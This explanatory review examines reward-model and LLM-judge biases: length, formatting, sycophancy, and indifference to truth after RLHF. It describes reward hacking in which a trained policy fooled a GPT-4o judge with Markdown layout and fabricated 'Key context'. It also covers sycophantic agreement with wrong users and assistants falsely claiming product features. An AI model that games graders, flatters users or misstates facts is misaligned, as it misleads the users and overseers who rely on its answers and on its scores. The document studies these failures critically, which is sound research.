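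Fein and colleagues edited a reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a response, without retraining it. They averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones, took the difference as a "length direction", and removed the component along that direction from each response's activations. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose correct solutions then rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on concise ones. In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K, however, average accuracy across the five reward models rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias apparently did little to reduce these models' accuracy when they chose among ordinary responses.

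A length correction can also fail even when it lowers the overall correlation between score and length. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, the correlation pooled across prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. Using one corrected model to select responses lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 percentage points.

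### When a length penalty costs accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also found that penalizing length can affect accuracy and confidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8 points, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

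The runs without a length penalty kept the starting model's accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models already favour confident statements. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter responses may also have left the model less room to recall the relevant facts.

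They call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one irrelevant feature pushes the policy towards another. This can happen because features are correlated. In 14,375 responses to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, responses endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. A preference for brevity could therefore favour flattery, although the trained policies showed no significant change in sycophancy.

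Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of responses, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that this cannot reveal substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test responses, and vary only the policy that training starts from. Every score computed on the test responses is identical across the cases, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each response. After training, two policies improve and two get worse, and one policy in each pair also drifts on another irrelevant feature. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to train a policy with and without the correction and compare the quality and other features of the responses. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this.

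### One run in sixteen

For layout, the most instructive case is a training run that went wrong by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes the run, one of 16 in which four models were each trained with four mixtures of reward to learn when to decline a question. This run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the response correct and 0 otherwise.

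For about 400 training steps, nothing unusual happened. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of responses that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 30% to about 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Su used only for evaluation. There was no such jump in any of the other 15 runs.

Su then examined a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, while 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Su does not explain why the 31.3% is so much lower than the 95% in the training curves. All the later tests use this sample, so they concern a policy that fooled the judge on about a quarter of the questions.

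Su calls an accepted response a phantom if it does not contain the reference answer. Phantoms made up 85% of accepted responses. If we treat string matching as the truth, the published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| | Starting model | After HotpotQA-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, contains reference answer | 7 of 12 | 7 of 10 |
| Accepted, does not contain it | 1 of 138 | 40 of 140 |
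| True-positive rate | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| False-positive rate | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Discrimination | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Judge–truth gap | −0.03 | 0.25 |

Judged accuracy rose almost sixfold, and the whole increase came from responses without the reference answer. GPT-4o still accepted responses containing the answer much more often than those without it, so its verdicts still depended on correctness, but less than before. However, the true-positive rates are based on only 10 and 12 responses. If GPT-4o really did accept 95% of responses at some point in training, and few of those were right, it must have barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones at that point.

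### How good is the evidence for a layout exploit?

Random errors by the judge cannot explain the result. Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five more times, and it accepted 32% to 34% of them each time. 95% to 97% of the responses got the same grade all five times.

String matching can miss a correct answer in different words, and it can credit a response that mentions the right answer and then rules it out. The second problem looks common. GPT-4o rejected five of the starting model's 12 matching responses, and ten of 15 in a run with mixed rewards. True accuracy may therefore be even lower than the match rate. Missed correct answers are unlikely to explain many of the 40 phantoms, because in each of the three ordinary runs that Su reports, only one or two accepted responses lacked a match.

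On HotpotQA, 59% of the trained policy's responses had Markdown headers (lines marked as headings), compared with at most 22% in any other run. The policy also used more bold type and bullet points, and wrote longer responses. To test whether layout alone could raise the score, Su had GPT-4o add structure to existing responses without changing the answers, then graded them again. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 as the rewriter. The figures are the percentages of responses accepted.

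| Policy and questions | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed rewards, SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA-only, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Starting model, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed rewards, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA-only, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting raised the ordinary policies' scores by 7 to 17 points. Su says the hacking policy gained nothing because its layout already suited the judge. Three of the hacking policy's four results fit that explanation, but its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o rewrote its answers.

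When GPT-4o reformatted the starting model's SimpleQA responses, 18 more were accepted. Only five of the previously rejected responses had contained the reference answer. If the reformatting changed only the layout, at least 13 of the newly accepted responses lacked that answer, so most of the benefit went to wrong answers.

However, GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have corrected wrong answers as well as changing the layout, since they store far more facts than a 4-billion-parameter model. Such corrections could explain why the starting model and the mixed-reward policy gained more from GPT-5's rewriting than from GPT-4o's, although GPT-5 may just be better at layout. Su could have checked by counting how many rewritten responses contained the reference answer, but reports no such count. Using a program to insert headers and bullets without changing the words would have avoided the problem.

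The policy had also learned more than layout. Su found that 55% of its HotpotQA responses had a section labelled "Key context", which Su describes as fabricated. Invented background may persuade a judge in ways that headers can't. On SimpleQA, reformatting took the starting model from 5.3% to at most 20%, while training took it to 31.3%. Layout alone could account for roughly half of the rise, or less if the rewriters also corrected answers.

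Su has since replaced the judge's long prompt, which had worked examples and detailed rules for borderline cases. The new prompt is a few lines instructing the judge to decide whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference and give a one-word verdict. Su also set the judge's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Su reports that the problem has not returned in many more runs. It appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old prompt, so at that rate another 16 runs would have about a 36% chance of not showing it. Su does not report grading the old responses with the new prompt, which would have been a more direct test.

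### Lists, bold type and emoji in preference data

A preference for structured answers similar to GPT-4o's also appears in the data that developers use to train reward models. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected responses in several large collections. Both people and GPT-4 more often preferred responses with lists, bold type and exclamation marks, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, but people did not.

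Better responses might simply use more lists, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. For each feature, they took 200 responses that had it, removed it and changed nothing else. A grader unaffected by the feature would choose the original about half the time. These are the percentages of pairs in which each grader chose the original.

| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
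| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

All five graders favoured bold type, but emoji helped with some and hurt with others. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX fine-tuned to remove other biases, prefers lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

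The percentages measure how often a feature wins, not how much reward it earns. When two responses have identical wording, even a tiny bonus decides which one wins. Such a bonus can still matter in training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If eight responses are otherwise equally good, a small bonus for bold type determines which ones the update reinforces.

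Very little data can bias a reward model toward lists. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a preference dataset, and the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the list version always won. This raised the rate to 71.5% when the pairs made up 0.14% of the dataset, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. Policies trained against biased reward models used more bold type and lists, especially when the reward model kept scoring fresh responses during training.

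Deleting every pair that contained bold type or lists removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. A better method gave the reward model two outputs, one trained to follow the formatting and the other trained not to correlate with it. Using the second output as the reward reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. Format bias was still a problem in 2026, when *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* listed paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, along with length, among the biases it aimed to correct.

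None of these tests separates right answers from wrong ones. Wu and Aji come closer in *Style Over Substance*, where they gave deliberately flawed answers to human and model evaluators. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* finds no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and more concrete measures of alignment.

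### Controlling for style on leaderboards

Public leaderboards face the same problem, since a developer can climb them by changing how a model writes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous responses and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, added style to that calculation. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

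1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + w·d))),

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, d lists the differences between the two responses in length and in numbers of headers, bold elements and lists, and w gives the weight of each. The calculation estimates the weights and the strengths together from the votes. A model that wins mainly because it writes long, heavily formatted responses then gets a lower strength.

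Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they ranked eight models with their corrected reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked two places higher than it did with an ordinary reward model, and Llama 3 70B ranked three places lower.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the Arena's controls to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard based on users' votes, which adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

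These adjustments can't separate the credit a long answer earns by being informative from the credit it gets for looking thorough, because the votes record only which response people preferred. If people vote for longer answers because they contain more useful information, the weight for length includes some of the effect of that information, and a model that gives fuller answers loses credit for it. Chen and colleagues note the same problem with tone, since a positive tone may go together with better answers.

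## Is sycophancy independent of the truth?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when the belief is wrong. A policy can add headings to any answer, but it can agree with a user only if the user has stated or implied a view. If a grader rewards agreement, the same answer to the same question gets a higher reward when the user seems to believe it, so the reward tracks the truth only to the extent that users' beliefs are correct.

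### Changing the user's view and nothing else

To measure sycophancy, researchers keep the question fixed and change what the user says about it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants factual questions, first with no opinion from the user and then with one. The user suggested the correct answer, doubted the correct answer or suggested a wrong one, and each time said they were unsure. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4.

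The same design works on a grader. Take a yes-or-no question and score both answers twice, once for a user who is right and once for a user who is wrong. Suppose the scores come out like this:

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 8 | 5 |
| Disagrees with the user | 6 | 3 |

Agreement adds two points whether the response is correct or wrong, so here it is a truth-independent exploit. Correctness adds three points. But a policy answering a particular user can choose from only two of the four combinations of agreement and correctness. If the user is right, it can agree and score 8 or disagree and score 3. If the user is wrong, it can correct the mistake and score 6 or agree and score 5. If agreement were worth four points, agreeing with the mistaken user would score 7, while correcting them would still score 6. Training would then make the policy less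 accurate for mistaken users and more accurate for everyone else.

### When users are right 70% of the time

An evaluator who does not record the user's view can mistake a policy's agreement with the user for knowledge. Suppose a policy always repeats the user's view on 200 yes-or-no questions. The correct answer is yes for half of them, and users are right 70% of the time. The table gives the number of questions to which the policy answers yes.

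| | True answer is yes | True answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| User thinks yes | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 |
| User thinks no | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 |
| All users | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Across all users, the policy is 70% accurate, and it answers yes 40 percentage points more often when yes is correct. Whatever the truth is, it always answers yes to users who think yes and never to the others. Its answers correlate with the truth only because the users' views do, so among users with the same view, its answers don't depend on the truth.

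These answers also add nothing to what users already think. Another policy might be 70% accurate but make its mistakes independently of the users'. The policy and the user would then both be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9%, so when they agreed, they would be right 84% of the time (49/58). Agreement from the first policy leaves the user's chance of being right at 70%.

A grader that accepts responses that agree with the user and rejects the rest can also pass a pooled test. If 70% of users are right and the grader grades one right and one wrong answer to each question, it accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for a discrimination of 0.40. Its discrimination is 2u − 1, where u is the share of users who are right. On popular misconceptions, where u might be 30%, its discrimination would be −0.40.

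### Do reward models pay for agreement?

Fein and colleagues applied the user-belief design to the five reward models whose length bias they had measured. For each model, they kept only the questions where the correct option scored highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user and recorded how often the suggested answer scored highest.

| Reward model | User is wrong | User is right |
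|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A reward model that ignored the user's view would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa favours the user's answer about equally often whether it is right or wrong. When the user supported the right answer, DeBERTa chose it only 60.2% of the time, even though it had got these questions right without a suggestion. A preference for agreement can't explain those errors. Any added suggestion seems to disrupt its scores, which may also explain some of the other models' errors. AllenAI-Llama-8B most clearly rewards agreement. It almost always kept the right answer when the user supported it, but switched to the user's answer more than half the time when the user was wrong.

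Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's length bias by removing one direction from its activations. The same method could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses. One plausible reason is that agreeing and being right often go together in preference data, so training does little to make a reward model represent them separately.

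### What people and an early preference model preferred

Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in human judgments. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used those features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

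The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and had a user state each one and ask for comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a plain correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the misconception. To make the sycophantic reply convincing, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a preference model (their term for a reward model) scored highest. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

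The 95% is probably due in part to detail, since the plain corrections explained nothing. The 45% is a fairer comparison, but Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to the misconception being true. The preference model may have contained some of the same errors, and it would then have scored the false reply higher even if the user had expressed no view. Scoring the same replies for a user who held the correct belief would have helped separate sycophancy from these errors.

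Crowd workers without internet access also compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no personal reason to want agreement.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 preference model did not simply make responses more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

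- answer sycophancy, where the user's opinion changes the accuracy of the answer
- feedback sycophancy, where a model praises a text more if the user likes it
- mimicry sycophancy, where a model repeats the user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet

When the researchers selected the best of up to 32 responses, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose, but the researchers report no rise in answer sycophancy. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

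Even where selection reduced sycophancy, much of it remained. In another test, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 preference model to select the best of 4,096 responses. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred a truthful response. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful response was available but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

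### Why optimization can raise or lower sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes agreement more common. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They define agreement purely as endorsing the user's stance, and then look at prompts where that stance is false. In the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(βr) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β the strength of optimization. The rate of agreement on a prompt changes by

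p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting rate, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) over agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is its average over all responses.

Suppose every agreeing response earns one point more than every correcting one, and β is 1. Optimization then raises a policy's rate of agreement with a false belief from 40% to 64%, or from 1% to less than 3%. Weak optimization toward a reward that favours agreement therefore adds little agreement with a mistake if the policy rarely agreed with it at first.

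Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Sycophancy can therefore rise, fall or stay the same on a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of prompt, which may help to explain the mixed results for Claude 2.

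Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement with false beliefs from rising. It penalizes agreement only on prompts where the user is wrong. In the example above, the penalty would be exactly one point. Applying this correction requires the ground truth about which users are wrong, which a learned grader was supposed to replace. A penalty on all agreement would not require it, but would also penalize agreement with users who are right.

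### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, finished the next day, and started withdrawing it on April 28. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, which had made responses "overly supportive but disingenuous".

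OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on May 2. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The company called this an early assessment and gave no results from training without the extra reward, so how much the ratings contributed remains unknown.

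Unlike ordinary preference data, ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that such raters will produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters, because they are more likely to share a mistake in the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture on the GPT-4o data.

OpenAI's checks before release did little to expose the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. The A/B tests used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. These measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected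 to do well on both.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

If a reward for agreement were the whole explanation, sycophancy should be absent before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, using 13 versions of open models, from base models trained only to continue text to the finished releases. On multiple-choice questions, they measured how strongly a model favoured its own answer and how far a claim moved it towards a different answer. They measured these separately because a model that starts out more certain will change its answer less often, even if the claim moves it just as far.

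Base models already shifted their answers towards a claim placed in the prompt, and a professor's claim shifted them more than an unreliable stranger's. A sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. Some of what researchers count as deference is therefore a response to seeing an answer mentioned.

When a user objected to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answer. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. The released models did this 6% to 52% of the time even on the questions where they had been most certain. The behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, so preference training did not introduce it. Preference training then increased the behaviour in one family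 of models and reduced it in another.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a large increase in sycophancy in a third model family. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. When a user objected to a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

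The preference data usually penalized agreement with users' mistakes. In pairs where only one response endorsed the user's premise, that response was preferred 10.6% of the time when the premise was false and 87.3% of the time when it was true. Anyone checking whether these preferences depended on the truth would have found that they did, and in the right direction.

The increase seems to have come from the models that wrote the responses. In the half of the data with the larger effect, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. Across 15 such pairs of models, the ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted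 most of the variation in the trained model's rate. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples without reducing sycophancy. The policy had apparently learned to resemble the larger model in general, including in how it responds to objections. This differs from exploiting a grader's preference for agreement, although the resulting behaviour looks the same.

### Is agreeing with the user a mistake?

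A user's opinion is also evidence about the right answer. In the 70% example, a policy with no information about a question would do best to repeat the user's answer. Now suppose the policy is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the user's. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the policy is right with probability 0.27/0.34, or 79%, and should keep its answer. If it is right only 60% of the time, that probability falls to 39% and it should switch. Most tests of sycophancy include only questions that the model first answered correctly, where switching is always harmful.

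Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat a user's claim mainly as evidence and give it too much weight. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with false claims from different sources. The models followed experts and reference works far more often than they followed users. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference. If the models had been seeking approval, they should have deferred to the user less in the private setting.

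The user did have some special influence, since an unsupported claim was more persuasive from the user than from a neutral third party. The private-grader result also describes how trained models behave but doesn't explain why. A reward for agreement could have taught a policy to give users' claims too much weight regardless of who was watching.

The argument is right that measuring only agreement is risky. When half the claims were correct and half were wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much less sycophantic. But Opus 5 also adopted a reliable source's answer only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. Prompts that discouraged sycophancy also made models less responsive to reliable sources. A developer who rewarded low agreement could end up with a stubborn model, so a test needs to include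 users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

### When there is no fact to check

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, which has no answer key. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy in these conversations as excessive protection of the user's "face", sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain. A model can protect the user's face by affirming them or by not challenging them. They compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 open-ended questions, using GPT-4o as the judge.

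| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Offers emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only indirect action, such as coping | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

Preference data seem to reward some of this. In 1,404 requests for advice from three datasets, the preferred responses contained more validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. The two groups did not differ in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing.

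Discrimination and the judge–truth gap both require a correct answer, so we can't calculate either for these responses. Cheng and colleagues found a partial substitute in 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They treated the top comment as the verdict. When the models had to choose a verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the posters whom Reddit had blamed, while GPT-4o cleared 52%. But Gemini also blamed 47% of the posters whom Reddit had cleared, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. If we treat the comments as the truth, discrimination is 0.35 for Gemini and 0.43 for GPT-4o. Gemini looked less sycophantic mostly because it was harsher on posters in general. The comments are only the opinions of Reddit users, so this comparison measures agreement with a crowd.

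Low sycophancy on factual questions does not guarantee low social sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least socially sycophantic of the eight models, although an earlier study had found it the most sycophantic of the models tested on factual questions. A developer who removed all agreement with false statements might therefore leave flattery and uncritical support in place.

Researchers disagree about how much support is excessive. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, objects that the scoring used by Cheng and colleagues counts warmth as sycophancy. Its researchers wrote cold replies designed to score as low as possible for sycophancy. The replies passed that scoring, but most failed a separate check for an appropriate amount of validation. If developers penalized high scores in training, a policy could avoid the penalty by becoming colder, without giving better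 advice.

One alternative is to measure how the advice affects people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

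## Does training for approval make a model stop reporting what it knows?

A policy can please users by agreeing with them only when they already have a view. Often they have none and want a fact, such as whether a television has an OLED screen. If they welcome good news and can't check it, training for approval may teach the policy to give good news regardless of the facts. To test this, researchers have to control what information the policy has when it answers.

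### One product, three versions of the facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues control what the assistant is told about the products in a simulated shop. A customer sees three products with their prices and asks which of them have a particular feature. The assistant's prompt also lists eight attributes of each product, which the customer cannot see. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers wrote three versions of the cheapest product's entry for the requested feature, keeping everything else the same. The entry says that the product has the feature (positive), says that it lacks the feature (negative), or doesn't specify (unknown). They chose the cheapest product because customers would be happiest if it had the feature, so honesty about it is most likely to disappoint them.

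A language model then read each reply and recorded what the assistant claimed about the feature. The table gives the percentages for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF.

| Fact in the assistant's prompt | Claims the feature | Says it is uncertain | Denies the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Unknown | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Negative | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

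After training, the assistant claimed that a missing feature was present 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%. When the listing gave no information about the feature, the assistant claimed it was present 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Llama-2-7B's rates rose similarly, from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was missing and from 22.3% to 79.1% when its presence was unknown.

The researchers summarize this table with Cramér's V, which is 0 when facts and claims are unrelated. It gives the fall in association mentioned earlier, from 0.575 to 0.269. The same formula applied to Llama-2-7B's figures gives a fall from about 0.43 to 0.21. Both lower values are above 0, so the claims still depended on the facts to some extent.

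Training hurt the customer mainly by making a "yes" less reliable. Before training, when the assistant said a product had the feature, the listing confirmed it 73% of the time. After training, the listing confirmed it 39% of the time. Claims made at random would have reached 33%, because the three versions were equally common in this experiment. A "no" remained about as reliable as before, with 75% of denials correct before training and 79% after it, but the trained assistant denied features much less often, in 11% of replies instead of 27%.

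### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues interpret the change as growing indifference to the truth, which is how Frankfurt defined bullshit. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this definition can apply to any process that rewards convincing assertions regardless of their accuracy.

The Bullshit Index, as defined earlier, is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. Written out, the correlation is

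r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)),

where μ₁ is the average belief in the statements the model asserts, μ₀ the average belief in the others, σ the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q the share of statements it asserts.

Four hypothetical assistants each describe 100 products. For 50 of the products, each assistant gives a probability of 0.9 that the feature is present, and for the other 50 it gives 0.1.

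| Assistant | Claims the feature, belief 0.9 | Claims the feature, belief 0.1 | r | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Consistent liar | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −1 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Eager seller | 50 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The consistent liar scores 0 because its claims still depend on its beliefs, since it always claims the opposite of what it believes. The researchers therefore also check the sign of r to distinguish a liar from an honest model.

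On the original marketplace scenarios, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). After training, the models asserted features much more often, especially when their measured belief was low.

One weakness of the index is that a high score can come from selective lying as well as from indifference to the truth. The eager seller scores 0.77, but it might consult its beliefs every time, tell the truth about good products and lie about most of the bad ones, which would make it a liar by Frankfurt's standard.

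Some of the trained assistants' replies look selective. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum with a HEPA filter, and the cheapest vacuum's listing did not specify its filter. The trained Llama-3-8B recommended it as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". The word "may" is consistent with the missing filter information, although one reply is weak evidence.

Liang and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. After training, an LLM judge found 57.8% more of it, and it was the misleading tactic most strongly associated with bad purchases. These labels are rough, because human annotators barely agreed on what counted as paltering.

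The index also becomes uninformative when beliefs or claims hardly vary. In a second set of scenarios, assistants discuss products and services with known drawbacks, and the reported indices are 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. The analysis included only cases where the prompt stated the drawback. A perfectly honest assistant would believe and disclose every drawback, leaving no variation to correlate, so an index near 1 is weak evidence of indifference here. The published correlations, −0.48 and −0.13, are also ten times too large to produce these indices.

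### What counts as the model's belief?

Liang and colleagues measured belief with a question that allowed only two replies, 1 for yes and 2 for no, and took the probabilities from the first token. When the listing doesn't specify the feature, neither reply is right, so the probability may reflect a guess or just a preference for one of the digits. They acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

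Another reason for caution is that first-token probabilities often misrepresent the answers that instruction-tuned models write out, as *My Answer is C* (2024) found. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example from Llama2-7b-Chat, which belongs to the same family as one of the marketplace models. Asking for a single digit probably reduces the problem, because the first token is then the whole answer.

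Whether one question can measure a belief seems to depend on the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of many uncertain facts, including requests for a probability and decisions about bets. They tested how well a single underlying number could predict the answers. For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary, and the answers were less consistent with each other. The marketplace models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are probably closer to the weak end.

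Training can change how a model answers questions, including questions about what it believes, without changing what it represents internally. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared models' answers with the results of linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. In every model, probes identified true statements almost perfectly, with or without negation. Several base models still answered poorly when the statement contained a negation, and post-training largely fixed this.

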